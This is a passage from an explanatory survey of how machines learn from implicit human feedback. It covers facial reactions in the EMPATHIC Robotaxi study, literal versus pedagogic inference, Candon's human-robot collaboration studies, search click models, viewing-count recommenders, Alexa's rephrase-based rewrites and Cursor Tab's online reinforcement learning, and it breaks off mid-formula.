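Suppose the owner's reward for a collision with the chair leg is −5. If she is watching, Ξ might give a 40% chance of a scowl in the next few seconds. If she is in the garden, the chance is zero, but the reward is still −5. Cui and colleagues therefore include the person's circumstances in the state, along with the positions of the vacuum and the chair. Her reaction also depends on her expectations, which change. The third collision may draw a bigger scowl than the first, or none if she has given up on the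 machine.

They do assume that R^H itself stays the same, which is convenient but not always safe. In *Towards Better Robot Learners*, Candon points out that how someone wants to work with a robot can vary even within a single interaction.

### Teachers and bystanders

Working backwards from a person's behaviour requires some idea of how she chose it, and a teacher chooses differently from someone who isn't trying to teach. A teacher who wants to convey "even numbers" with three examples will pick 2, 18 and 202 rather than 2, 2 and 2, because a learner who saw only 2s would conclude that "even number" means "the number 2". Random draws from a finite set of even numbers are equally likely to produce either sequence.

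Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, applied this idea to actions. Call a sequence of actions j and a possible reward function R. An onlooker who assumes that the person is simply doing the task uses Bayes' rule:

P_observing(R | j) ∝ P_doing(j | R) P(R).

Someone who is showing the task chooses her actions by what that onlooker would conclude from them:

P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α.

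The exponent α controls how strongly she favours the sequence that best reveals R. If α is zero, she picks at random, and if it is very large, she always picks that sequence.

In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others for how well a partner did after watching them. The people with partners took more revealing routes in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the rest, even though reaching the goal already revealed where it was. In a second experiment, with 58 people, some coloured tiles were safe and others took away points. On average, people who were showing the task looped back 1.38 times over tiles they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times for people who were just doing it. The researchers then gave both sets of routes to a standard algorithm for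 inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. The algorithm learned the tile values better from the people who were showing the task, even though it assumes that nobody is teaching.

A machine that learns from bystanders starts at a disadvantage, because they do nothing to make their behaviour informative. It can make things worse by mistaking a bystander for a teacher. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that watches someone walk and tries to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. The robot already knows that the pavement is fine. If grass is allowed too, a *literal* person, who just wants to reach her destination, is equally likely to use either, while a *pedagogic* person, who wants the robot to learn, always walks on the grass.

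Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and sees her take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes she is literal, reasons that she would do this half the time if grass were allowed and every time if it weren't. Its probability that grass is allowed falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A pedagogic robot reasons that a teacher would have used the grass if she could, so its probability falls to zero. If she was only walking to the shops, the pedagogic robot has become certain on weak evidence, and no later observation can raise a probability of zero. If she was teaching, the literal robot learns too little from her choice, but this error shrinks with more evidence. After five walks on the pavement, its probability is down to 1/33.

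Milli and Dragan prove a general version. Let U be the payoff that the person and the robot share, H₀ and H₁ the literal and pedagogic person, and R₀ and R₁ the literal and pedagogic robot. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The left-hand inequality holds because R₁ is by definition the best response to H₁. The middle one holds because H₁ adapts her behaviour to the literal robot, and so does at least as well with it as H₀ does. The right-hand one holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The literal robot therefore has the better worst case. It isn't the better choice for every person, because in theory someone who is teaching does at least as well with a pedagogic robot.

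With real people, even that advantage disappeared. Milli and Dragan reused the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment and found that the literal robot inferred the rewards more accurately even when people had been asked to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the reason seems to be that not everyone who is told to teach does so. The pedagogic model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of the people asked to teach.

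All this evidence concerns people carrying out a task, but the same mistake is easy to make with reactions such as scowls. A robot that assumes its owner is teaching it will treat her silence as approval, because she would have objected if it had done something wrong. But even the attentive participants in the dance study by Hayes and colleagues let many mistakes pass without frowning.

With implicit feedback, the literal assumption that the person isn't teaching is correct by definition. But the robot still needs to know how people behave when they aren't teaching. This is fairly easy for walking, because people mostly take efficient routes. There is no comparable theory of when people scowl, so the robot has to learn that from recordings.

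### Learning what faces mean

EMPATHIC, a method from Cui and colleagues, has two stages. In the first, people watch a machine do a task whose rewards the researchers know, and a neural network learns a reaction mapping, which estimates those rewards from the people's reactions. In the second, someone watches a machine that isn't given the rewards for its task, and the machine uses the mapping's estimates instead.

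The training stage works only if the people watching care about the same rewards as the researchers, so Cui and colleagues tied participants' pay to those rewards. In the task, Robotaxi, a taxi drives around an 8-by-8 grid and gets +6 for picking up a passenger, −1 for hitting a roadblock and −5 for hitting a parked car. Each participant started with $12 in poker chips, spent $4 to hire a taxi for each of three episodes, and gained or lost chips according to how it did. At the end they exchanged the chips for a gift card. Participants also chose the taxi's appearance, which the researchers hoped would make them more invested in its success.

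Cui and colleagues deliberately made the taxi drive badly. After each pickup or crash, it chose passengers, roadblocks or parked cars at random as its target and drove as if that target were worth +6. At every step it also had a 10% chance of choosing again. The researchers guessed that people would react more strongly to a taxi that seemed to have a plan and then abandoned it.

A camera filmed each participant's face at 30 frames per second. OpenFace 2.0, an existing toolkit for analysing faces, measured the head's position and the activity of particular facial muscles, such as those that lower the eyebrows, in every frame. Nods and shakes needed extra processing because a single frame can't show them. The researchers subtracted the head's average position to remove differences in how people sat, then used a Fourier transform to measure how quickly the head moved back and forth. They merged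 neighbouring frames by keeping the largest value of each measurement, which shortened the recording without losing brief expressions.

The network took in a window of these merged frames around each event and put out three probabilities, one for each possible reward. In training, it adjusted its parameters to reduce

L = L_class + λ₁L_sign + λ₂L_gesture.

L_class penalises the network for giving the correct reward a low probability. L_sign adds a penalty for confusing good events with bad ones, since mistaking −5 for −1 is less serious than mistaking it for +6. L_gesture comes from a side task. Two of the researchers had watched the videos without seeing the taxi and marked every smile, pout, raised eyebrow, frown, nod, head shake and eye-roll. The network had to reproduce their marks as well as estimate the reward, which helped it learn from a small set of recordings.

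The network's input was only the face and head, with nothing about the taxi, so Cui and colleagues could later use the same network on a different machine. It estimates the reward from the reaction, whereas Ξ gives the probability of the reaction from the reward. Milli and Dragan also prove that a model can be better at predicting what people do and still be worse at inferring what they want, which makes it sensible to estimate the reward from the reaction.

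### One update by hand

In the second stage the taxi knows that the three rewards are +6, −1 and −5, but not which belongs to which kind of object. There are six ways of assigning them. Let m be one of these rankings, q the event that has just happened, and x the recorded reaction. The taxi updates its beliefs by

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) P(m).

Cui and colleagues derive this from Bayes' rule, assuming that a reaction alone, without the event that caused it, favours no ranking over another. For each ranking m, the taxi looks up the reward m gives to the object it just hit, and multiplies its current belief in m by the network's probability for that reward. It then rescales the six results so that they add up to 1.

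Suppose the taxi hits a parked car and the person watching frowns. The network's outputs here are invented: 0.2 for +6, 0.3 for −1 and 0.5 for −5. Each of the six rankings starts with a probability of 1/6. The taxi multiplies that probability by the network's output for the value the ranking gives parked cars: 0.5 for the two rankings that give them −5, 0.3 for the two that give them −1, and 0.2 for the two that give them +6. The six products add up to 2.0 × 1/6, and dividing by this total gives the two rankings in which parked cars are worst a probability of 0.25 each.

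The taxi then picks up a passenger, and the person nods. Suppose the outputs are now 0.6 for +6, 0.3 for −1 and 0.1 for −5. The correct ranking gets 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, and dividing that by 0.37, the sum of all six products, gives about 0.41. Finally, the taxi hits another parked car and the person laughs. The invented outputs for this laugh are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | At the start | After the frown | After the nod | After the laugh |
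|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The top row is the true ranking. It remains the most likely throughout, but the laugh lowers its probability considerably because the network wrongly classified the laugh as pleasure. This does little immediate harm, because the taxi follows whichever ranking is most likely, and both of the top two rows send it after passengers.

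The taxi can take much longer to recover from a mistake if it starts with the wrong belief. Cui and colleagues tried six different sets of starting beliefs on their recordings, and the taxi eventually settled on the correct ranking in four of them. The hardest starting belief to correct gave 90% probability to the second row, where only the two penalties are swapped. They recommend starting with equal probabilities unless there is a good reason not to.

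### How well it worked

Before training anything, the researchers checked whether a human could get enough information from the participants' faces. Six of them each watched one shortened episode per participant, 17 in all, with coloured masks hiding what the objects were, and tried to rank the three kinds of object from the participants' reactions. They scored their rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse, and 0 on average for guessing.

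The six people who had designed the experiment scored 0.209 on average. With three objects there are three pairs to put in order, so this means they got about 60% of pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. The average was not significantly better than chance (p = 0.078). The best of the six scored 0.569, or about 78% of pairs, which was significant even after a correction for testing six people. One of the others did worse than guessing. The best score shows that the information was there, but most of the six could extract little of it, even with a lifetime of practice at reading faces.

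The researchers trained the network on two of each participant's episodes and tested it on the third. Its rankings were better than chance (p = 0.0024). They were still better than chance without the side task that used the hand-marked gestures, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.0207). A small p-value means that luck is an unlikely explanation for the result, but the rankings could still be inaccurate, and accuracy varied a lot between participants. The network had also seen every participant's face in training, so this test doesn't show whether it would work on strangers.

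In the live sessions, ten people the network had not seen before watched a taxi that changed its driving in response to their faces. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than it would have by driving at random, and in eight the difference was significant. In seven, it ended up giving the highest probability to rankings that led to the best driving, but it was confident that passengers were worth the most in only three.

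Because of the pandemic, Cui and colleagues had to run these sessions informally, with friends, in their own homes. They didn't pay the friends or have them practise driving the taxi first, and they suspect that both changes made the results worse. If so, the sessions are mildly encouraging, because the mapping worked on people who had no money at stake. But the friends may have taken more interest in the taxi than most people would, or guessed what the camera was for.

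The last test used the network with a different machine, a robot arm that sorted objects on a table. The arm was supposed to put aluminium cans in a recycling bin and leave everything else. Fourteen of the original participants each watched seven of eight pre-programmed movements. An arm reaching for a can takes much longer than a taxi hitting a roadblock, so the network's short window no longer covered the whole event. The researchers therefore had the network score every moment as positive or negative, then averaged the scores over the whole movement and over everyone who watched it.

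The resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the correct one (p = 0.034). This is the study's most impressive result, but it also needs the most cautious interpretation, because it rests on only eight movements, whose average scores ranged from 0.045 to 0.163, and pools the reactions of many people. A home robot usually has only one or two people to watch. If they react no more clearly than these participants, it will need many more events to produce an order this accurate.

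### Smiles and timing

Smiles made up a large share of the gestures the researchers marked in the recordings, but they had no strong connection with either good or bad events. Frowns did go with bad events and nods with good ones. The results for smiles don't support the most common assumption in earlier work, that a smile means approval. Cui and colleagues point out that other researchers had already found people smiling out of frustration as well as delight. Hayes and colleagues had counted more smiles when their robot got the dance wrong.

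This doesn't contradict the sketching experiment by Jaques and colleagues, where amusement did go with higher ratings. A drawing of a cat is supposed to be charming, so amusement suggests that it succeeded. A taxi crashing into a parked car at your expense can also be funny, but the crash is a failure. The meaning of a smile depends on the task, and the EMPATHIC network leaves out information about the task so that it can work on more than one machine.

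The gestures were also poor indicators of how bad an event was. Most occurred in very similar patterns around −1 and −5 events, so an observer could tell from a single frown that something had gone wrong, but not whether it was a roadblock or a car.

Timing caused as much trouble as meaning. Reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. They can come first because people anticipate events, as when someone watching her taxi sees it heading straight for a parked car. Suppose the taxi picks up a passenger and hits a car three seconds later, and she frowns halfway between the two. The frown could be an early reaction to the crash or a late reaction to the pickup. If the taxi attributes the frown to the pickup, it learns that she disliked the pickup when she actually liked it.

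Frowns and nods most often began about a second and a half after the event. When Cui and colleagues searched for the best settings for their network, the time window that worked best began at the event. The network therefore didn't use people's anticipation, although anticipation was common. This makes some sense, because a person who braces for a crash may be wrong. But the taxi has to wait for the window to close before it can use a reaction.

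Timing also limited what the network could learn to estimate. Cui and colleagues tried training it on measures of performance other than reward, such as whether each action was the best one available or how surprising it was, but all these attempts failed on new recordings. The likely reason is that those measures can change from one step to the next, while a face barely changes in half a second, so the network gets nearly identical faces with different labels. Passengers and crashes are easier because some time usually passes between them.

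### What happens when the person is busy

Cui and colleagues paid the 17 participants according to the taxi's earnings, so the researchers knew what the participants wanted and had correct answers to train on. The participants sat in a quiet room with nothing else to look at, so the researchers also knew what they were reacting to. These conditions made the experiment possible, but they removed two of the hardest parts of the problem. Most of the participants were also computer science students, with an average age of 20.

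The taxi's learning system was also given the times of important events and six possible rankings to choose from. A robot vacuum has no such list, so it would have to work out that the owner cares about the chair leg before it could learn how much. The study therefore shows that a machine can learn from facial expressions which of a few known outcomes an attentive person prefers. It doesn't show that a machine can learn from someone who is cooking dinner. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this and name learning from people who are attending to their own tasks as the natural next step.

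Kate Candon, then a doctoral student at Yale, admired EMPATHIC and at first wanted to work on implicit feedback alone, she says in AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025). She had people play a version of the arcade game Space Invaders online with an artificial partner while a camera recorded their faces. Her team could use the players' expressions, gaze and head movements to predict reasonably well which kinds of partner behaviour they preferred.

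In one clip from that study, a player looks confused and upset because an alien has just hit her spaceship and she has lost a life for the first time. A model trained to read faces would probably count her expression against her partner, who had nothing to do with it. This mistake could hardly arise in Robotaxi, where participants had no task of their own. In any real collaboration, people react to their own mistakes and bad luck as well as to the robot's, and their faces alone don't show which they are reacting to. Candon concluded that "using implicit feedback only was just so hard", and began to combine it with explicit feedback.

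Busy people forget to give explicit feedback. In another Space Invaders study, players sat next to a small humanoid robot and could tell it whether it was doing well, but they gave little feedback because they were concentrating on the game. Candon's team had the robot remind them to give feedback, either to help it become a better teammate or to help "us" become a better team. The "us" version didn't get more feedback, but it did make people feel that their feedback was more helpful.

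### Learning from what people do

Her next study, *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), did not use faces. A robot arm passed ingredients to a person making a pizza. The robot knew which toppings the pizza needed but not how the person liked to work, such as whether the cheese went on before the sauce or how many ingredients could be on the table at once. It could learn from the person's actions and from buttons the person could press to approve or disapprove of what it did.

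The method represents preferences as a list of weights, w, and assumes that the same weights apply to both partners. Someone who puts cheese on first presumably also wants the robot to hand her the cheese first. It then assumes that she chooses her actions by

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β R_H(s, a)).

R_H(s, a), which depends partly on w, is the reward she gets for action a in situation s. The number β measures how consistently she chooses the better option. The robot treats each action she takes as one she preferred to the others available at that moment, and adjusts w to make her actions and button presses as probable as possible.

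A robot that sets β too high will treat a casual choice as a firm preference. Suppose she could add either cheese or sauce, and the robot is considering two theories: adding cheese first is worth one point more to her than adding sauce, or one point less. She adds the cheese. If β is 0.1, her choice favours the first theory by only 1.1 to 1. If β is 1, the odds are 2.7 to 1, and if β is 10, they are about 22,000 to 1. In simulations, wrong values of β made the robot's estimates worse, especially when it assumed that a fairly inconsistent person was very consistent. The pedagogic robot made much the same mistake when it became certain about the grass.

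Many of these actions are behaviour traces, because adding cheese need not be a reaction to anything the robot did. Others are clearly reactions. If the robot hands her olives and she moves them aside, she shows that it was the wrong moment for olives, without meaning to teach the robot anything. The method treats both kinds of action in the same way, which works because it infers only how she likes to work, not whether she was pleased with the robot.

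In 100 simulated collaborations, each making ten pizzas, the robot's final estimate of the weights was an average distance of 0.15 from the truth when it used both the person's button presses and her actions, compared with 0.25 using only buttons and 0.24 using only actions. But unlike real people, the simulated person pressed a button after every robot action, always pressed the right one, and acted according to the formula the robot assumed.

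Candon and colleagues then recorded 21 people as they each made three pizzas with the real robot, and later ran the learning method on the recordings.

| What the robot learned from | Distance from the true weights | Share of robot actions that conflicted with the person's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 1.005 | 47% |
| Actions only | 0.911 | 33% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36% |

The kind of feedback had an overall effect on distance from the true weights that was not quite significant (p = 0.07), and Candon and colleagues rightly urge caution about it. The buttons did worst on both measures. It is unclear whether adding them to the actions helped, since the combination came closest to the true weights but produced slightly more conflicts than actions alone. The conflicts matter more in practice, because a person notices being handed the wrong ingredient but never sees the weights.

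The participants had also picked their preferences from a list, and an experimenter had gone through examples with them to make sure they understood. That gave Candon and colleagues a true answer to compare with, much as the payments did in Robotaxi. People in their own kitchens have preferences that nobody has listed, and they may not always follow them.

### Noticing that something went wrong

A robot that only has to notice its own mistakes may not need to know exactly what a reaction means. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) describes a two-phase system that detects a robot's errors from the behavior of people around it. The system relies on the finding that people give off more social signals of any kind when a robot makes a mistake. The dance study fits this pattern, since a smile that doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones can still contribute to a general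 rise in social signals.

Such a detector has to work for mistakes that nobody anticipated, and according to the paper, earlier systems have had trouble generalising to new people, tasks and kinds of error. It would also be wrong about Candon's player, whose face became very active when she lost a life, and would miss mistakes made in front of people who hardly react.

To make progress on these problems, researchers need recordings in which the same people both react and give explicit verdicts, so they can compare the two. Candon's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, presents one such collection, REACT, which covers two different interactions with robots. She also reports that models predict people's preferences more accurately when they account for what else is happening in the interaction.

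In the AIhub interview, Candon suggests that the two kinds of feedback might also be combined by having the robot ask a question when a person visibly reacts. After seeing the player look upset, the robot could ask whether it had done something wrong, and she could tell it about the alien. She would have to stop playing to answer, but the robot would interrupt her only when it had some reason to.

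## Which everyday products learn from what people do?

Candon and colleagues studied 21 people making pizzas. A company with a popular product can learn from millions of people, usually without a camera, because their clicks, viewing habits, spoken requests and key presses already pass through its software. Someone still has to interpret these signals, and the likely mistakes differ across search, recommendation, voice assistants and code completion.

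### Clicks on search results

A search engine can record which results it showed, in what order, and which ones the searcher clicked. The simplest way to turn this record into training data is to count each click as a vote for the page. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) identified problems with this method by tracking people's eyes while they used Google.

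In the first part of the study, Cornell students looked up the answers to ten questions, such as where New York's tallest mountain is. The 29 students with usable recordings looked at the first and second results about equally often, but clicked the first far more. They may have done so because Google had put the better result first. To check, the researchers recruited more students, secretly reordered the results for some of them, and asked separate judges to rank the results by how promising they looked.

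When the judges preferred the second result to the first, students who clicked only one of the two still chose the first in 5 of 7 cases with Google's normal order, and in 10 of 17 cases when the researchers had swapped the top two. The numbers are small, but they suggest position bias, the tendency to click an item because of where it is shown. Clicks also depended on the quality of the other results. When the researchers reversed the whole list, students clicked results that the judges considered worse. A click therefore shows that a result looked better than the others the person noticed, which may all have been bad.

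As a remedy, Joachims and colleagues tested reading clicks as comparisons between results. If someone clicks the third result after skipping the first two, the system records a preference for the third over each of the other two. If they click the first, third and fifth, it records a preference for the third over the second, and for the fifth over the second and fourth. In the first part of the study, these preferences agreed with the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time. Guessing would have agreed 50% of the time, and the judges agreed with one another 89.5% of the time.

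The rule assumes that people look at the results they skip, and they usually do. In an eye-tracking study, before clicking the third result, students had looked at the second about 83% of the time and the first about 74%. The eye-tracker probably missed some looks at those two results, since it also missed about 4% of looks at the third.

A high rate of agreement with judges can be misleading, though. Another rule, which treats a clicked result as better than the unclicked one just below it, agreed with the judges 84.1% of the time on the same data. But Joachims and colleagues calculated that someone who blindly clicked the first result every time would score 62.4% under this rule, because the rule mostly confirms an order that was already fairly good. When they reversed Google's order, this rule scored only 70.0%, while the rule about skipped results scored 83.0%.

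The rule about skipped results has the opposite problem. A click on the first result produces no preferences, because the user skipped nothing above it, so the system collects evidence only against the order it displayed. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, point out that a system trained on such preferences tends to reverse its own ranking unless its designers add something to prevent it.

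They propose weighting the clicks instead. If people look at a position with probability p, each click there counts 1/p times, so a click at a position people look at a quarter of the time counts 1/0.25 = 4 times.

Suppose 1,000 people make the same search, and all of them look at page A in first place but only a quarter look at page B in fifth. A would be useful to 100 of them and B to 200. If people click whatever they look at and find useful, A gets 100 clicks and B gets about 50, so ranking by raw clicks puts A first. Weighting corrects for this by counting each click on B as four, because only a quarter of people looked at it. A's total stays at 100 and B's rises to about 200, the number of people it would help.

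To train a ranking system S, the method minimises

(1/n) Σ rank(y | S) / p,

where n is the number of searches, the sum runs over all clicked pages y, rank(y | S) is the place that S would give the page, and p is the chance that people looked at the place where they clicked it. In the example, keeping A above B gives a sum of 100 × 1 + 200 × 2 = 500, and putting B on top gives 400, so B wins. The sum contains only clicked pages, so the method never has to guess whether someone rejected a page or failed to see it.

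This estimate is correct on average if its assumptions hold, but it can be unreliable for individual pages. If people look at a position 1% of the time, one accidental click there counts as 100, and if they never look, there are no clicks to multiply. The simple version also assumes that a result's position stops mattering once people look at it. But the students who looked at both top results still favoured the first, an effect that a more elaborate estimate of p could allow for.

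The system's operators also have to estimate p. Joachims and colleagues do so with a small experiment that randomly moves results from other positions to the top and compares how often people click them. The experiment takes none of the searchers' time directly, but some of them get a worse list.

### Time spent on a page

A search engine may also be able to record dwell time, which is how long someone stays on a page. Unlike a click, dwell time is measured after the person has seen the page, but it can be misleading. Someone looking for New York's tallest mountain may find the answer in three seconds and leave satisfied, or spend three minutes failing to find it.

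*Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) describes mixed early evidence on reading time. Two studies found that people spent longer on news stories that interested them, and a third found that reading time and scrolling could predict relevance in ordinary browsing. For search, Kelly and Belkin found that reading time did not indicate relevance, because it varied too much between people and tasks. Fox and colleagues got better results by combining it with other measures, such as how the person left the results page. These findings are compatible, since reading time seems to be a poor guide alone but useful when a system also knows something about what the person was trying to do.

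All this work dates from when researchers were developing these methods, and it doesn't show what search engines run today. Even then, companies were not very open about their methods. According to the 2007 paper, Direct Hit was the first commercial search engine to use click data, and its exact method was unpublished.

### What people watch and buy

Someone who has never watched a programme may not know it exists, whereas a searcher who skips a result has usually had it on her screen. Hu, Koren and Volinsky's 2008 paper, *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, proposed a way to learn from viewing records without assuming that people disliked everything they hadn't watched.

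Four weeks of records from about 300,000 television set-top boxes covered about 17,000 programmes. The value r_ui is the number of times viewer u watched programme i. It is 0.7 if she watched 70% of the programme once, and 2 if she watched all of it twice.

It is tempting to use r_ui like a star rating, but Hu and colleagues argue that it measures something else. A viewer may watch her favourite film once and a series that she quite likes every week. Repeated viewing mainly shows that the first time wasn't an accident. They therefore split each observation into a preference, p_ui, and a confidence, c_ui:

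p_ui = 1 if r_ui > 0, and 0 otherwise;

c_ui = 1 + α r_ui.

"Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets" calculates confidence in a viewer's preference as 1 + α × r_ui, where r_ui is the number of times viewer u has watched programme i, and reports that α = 40 worked well. A programme the viewer has never seen then gets a preference of 0 with a confidence of 1. One she has watched once gets a preference of 1 with a confidence of 41, and a second viewing raises the confidence to 81. The same formula works for purchases, with r_ui as the number of times a customer has bought an item.

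As in the MovieLens experiment, the system gives each viewer and each programme a short list of numbers, here x_u and y_i, and multiplies the two to predict the preference. It chooses the lists to minimise

Σ c_ui (p_ui − x_u · y_i)²,

plus a penalty that stops the numbers from growing too large. The sum covers every combination of viewer and programme. Suppose the system predicts 0.5 for a programme that the viewer has watched once and 0.5 for one that she has never watched. It is wrong by the same amount both times, but the first error adds 41 × 0.25 = 10.25 to the sum and the second adds only 0.25. The system can therefore predict that she would like an unwatched programme at very little cost.

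Systems that learn from star ratings generally leave out unrated items, which works because the ratings include low ones. A system that learns from viewing records has to include unwatched programmes, because they are its only evidence of what a viewer dislikes. Without them, every preference would be 1, and the system could do well by predicting that everybody likes everything. But a viewer may also have missed a programme because she was out, had never heard of it, or was watching a favourite on another channel. Hu and colleagues suggest that these cases deserve different levels of confidence, but they gave them all the same one to keep the computation manageable.

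Purchases and viewings can also be misleading. A customer may buy a present that she wouldn't want herself, and a television may be on while its owner sleeps. Hu and colleagues reduced the television problem by giving less weight to each successive programme that played without a change of channel. The third in a row counted half as much as usual, and the fifth hardly counted.

Recorders were another nuisance, because some had taped the same programme for many hours a day and pushed r_ui into the hundreds. For the television data, the researchers therefore used a different confidence formula,

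c_ui = 1 + α log(1 + r_ui/ε),

with ε = 0.00000001. This almost flattens the differences between large counts, so a programme watched 100 times gets only about 25% more confidence than one watched once. Unfortunately it does much the same at the other end. Watching 1% of a programme produces about three-quarters as much confidence as watching all of it, which seems generous to people flipping through channels. Hu and colleagues mention that a minimum viewing time could be required before the preference becomes 1, which would help.

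They tested the method on the following week's viewing, leaving out programmes the viewer had watched in the first four weeks. The table gives the average position, in the system's list for each viewer, of the programmes that viewer went on to watch, where 0% is the top and 100% the bottom. The methods in the last three rows describe each viewer and each programme with 100 numbers.

| How the system ranked programmes | Average place of what people watched |
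|---|---|
| At random | 50% |
| Most popular first | 16.46% |
| Using the viewing counts as if they were ratings | 13.40% |
| Using watched or not watched, with equal confidence | 10.49% |
| Using watched or not watched, with different confidence | 8.56% |

Treating the counts as ratings worked less well than ignoring how often people had watched, which supports the argument that counts don't measure liking. The confidence weights improved the result further. More viewing history hardly helped, except for viewers who had almost none. The researchers suspect that the most heavily used televisions are often shared by several people with different tastes.

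Hu and colleagues could not observe how people reacted to the recommendations, so they tested how well the system predicted what people would watch anyway. The viewing records mostly capture what people did, so they don't show whether the recommender is useful to the household. The researchers acknowledge this, noting that a recommender is meant to point people to things they might otherwise have missed.

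### Rephrased requests to Alexa

When someone rephrases a request, the new wording often shows what the system should have offered instead, which a click or a viewing record does not. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes how Amazon used rephrasings to correct its voice assistant, Alexa.

Suppose a customer asks for the band Imagine Dragons, but Alexa transcribes this as "play maj and dragons" and replies that it can't find that artist. Some customers repeat the request more clearly, some ask for pop music instead, and some give up. A pattern in what thousands of customers ask for next can be reliable evidence of what the original request meant, even though a single customer's next request is not.

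The system started with three months of anonymised records from millions of customers and divided them into sessions, starting a new one whenever more than 45 seconds passed between requests. It treated differently worded requests as the same if Alexa interpreted them in the same way. Each session ended in either failure or success. It was a failure if the customer cut Alexa off with a word like "stop", or gave up after Alexa couldn't handle the request, and otherwise a success. (Ponnusamy and colleagues call "stop" explicit feedback, but by intent it is implicit, because the customer wants the music to stop and isn't trying to improve Alexa.)

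The system then counted how often each request led to each other request, to success and to failure. These counts gave it a Markov chain, a network in which each step has a fixed probability that depends only on the current position. For a failed request s, it scored each possible replacement t by

P(success | t) × Σ P⁽ⁿ⁾(t | s).

The first factor is the chance that a session ends successfully immediately after t. The second is the sum, over all n, of the chances of getting from s to t in n steps.

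Suppose a voice assistant hears 100 customers' requests as "play maj and dragons". Sixty of them next say "play Imagine Dragons", which succeeds 90% of the time, 20 say "play pop music", which succeeds 95% of the time, and 20 give up. Each new request is scored by multiplying the share of customers who switched to it by its success rate. Imagine Dragons scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and pop music scores 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. Success rate alone would have favored pop music, even though three times as many customers asked for Imagine Dragons.

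If no replacement scores better than the original request, the system leaves the request alone. Otherwise it stores the request and its replacement in a table, and the next time the request comes up, it substitutes the replacement before Alexa interprets it. It doesn't ask the customer to confirm, since that would annoy them again. The system updates the table daily and drops rewrites that do significantly worse than the original wording.

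In a test that lasted more than two weeks, the rewrites reduced the rate of failed interactions by more than 30% compared with no rewriting. This is Amazon's own figure, and it seems to cover only the Alexa requests that the system rewrote. Three months after the launch, 11.8 rewrites were significantly improving customers' experience for every one that was making it worse, so about 8% of the rewrites with a clear effect were harmful.

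Some of the bad rewrites came from customers who had changed their minds. The system rewrote a request for "Carter Five" by Lil Wayne as "Carter Four". Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that the original request may have failed for a while, so people asked for something similar. In other cases, customers had tried so many different things that the only request they had in common was a vague one, so "play swaggy playlist" became "shuffle my songs". The system treated these later requests as corrections, although the customers were settling for something else.

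The definition of success also includes sessions in which Alexa makes a mistake, such as playing the wrong song, and the customer doesn't bother to object.

The paper's claim that the system learned "without any manual annotation" also needs qualifying, because human annotators checked 5,679 rewrites before the launch and Amazon continued to send samples to annotators every week.

Once the rewrites were in use, they also changed the records that the system learned from. If Alexa already replaces "maj and dragons", customers no longer need to repeat themselves, and the evidence that the rewrite is needed disappears from the log. A follow-up paper, *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022), reports that a system which ignores its own influence makes more mistakes over time, both by rewriting requests it should leave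 alone and by missing ones it should rewrite. The paper describes a version that takes earlier rewrites into account, and reports that it reduced failures by up to 31.22% and adapted faster when many customers' preferences changed.

### Suggestions that programmers accept or ignore

Code completion has a much shorter feedback loop. As a programmer types, the editor suggests what might come next, and she can accept the suggestion by pressing Tab. She does this because she wants the code, so the keypress is implicit feedback, although it looks a lot like a vote.

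Cursor is a code editor whose suggestions come from a model called Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) explains how the company behind Cursor trained Tab on which suggestions users accepted and rejected. Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and the company reports that this amounted to over 400 million requests a day.

Showing a bad suggestion interrupts the programmer, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing. Suppose Cursor wants it to make a suggestion only if the user is at least 25% likely to accept. Jain's simplified example gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

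0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance has an expected reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so in the second case the model does better by showing nothing. This approach doesn't need a separate model to predict p. An earlier version of GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, used a separate filter that hid suggestions scoring below 15%.

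Cursor adjusts the model with a policy gradient method, which estimates how a change to the model's parameters, θ, would affect its average reward, J:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)].

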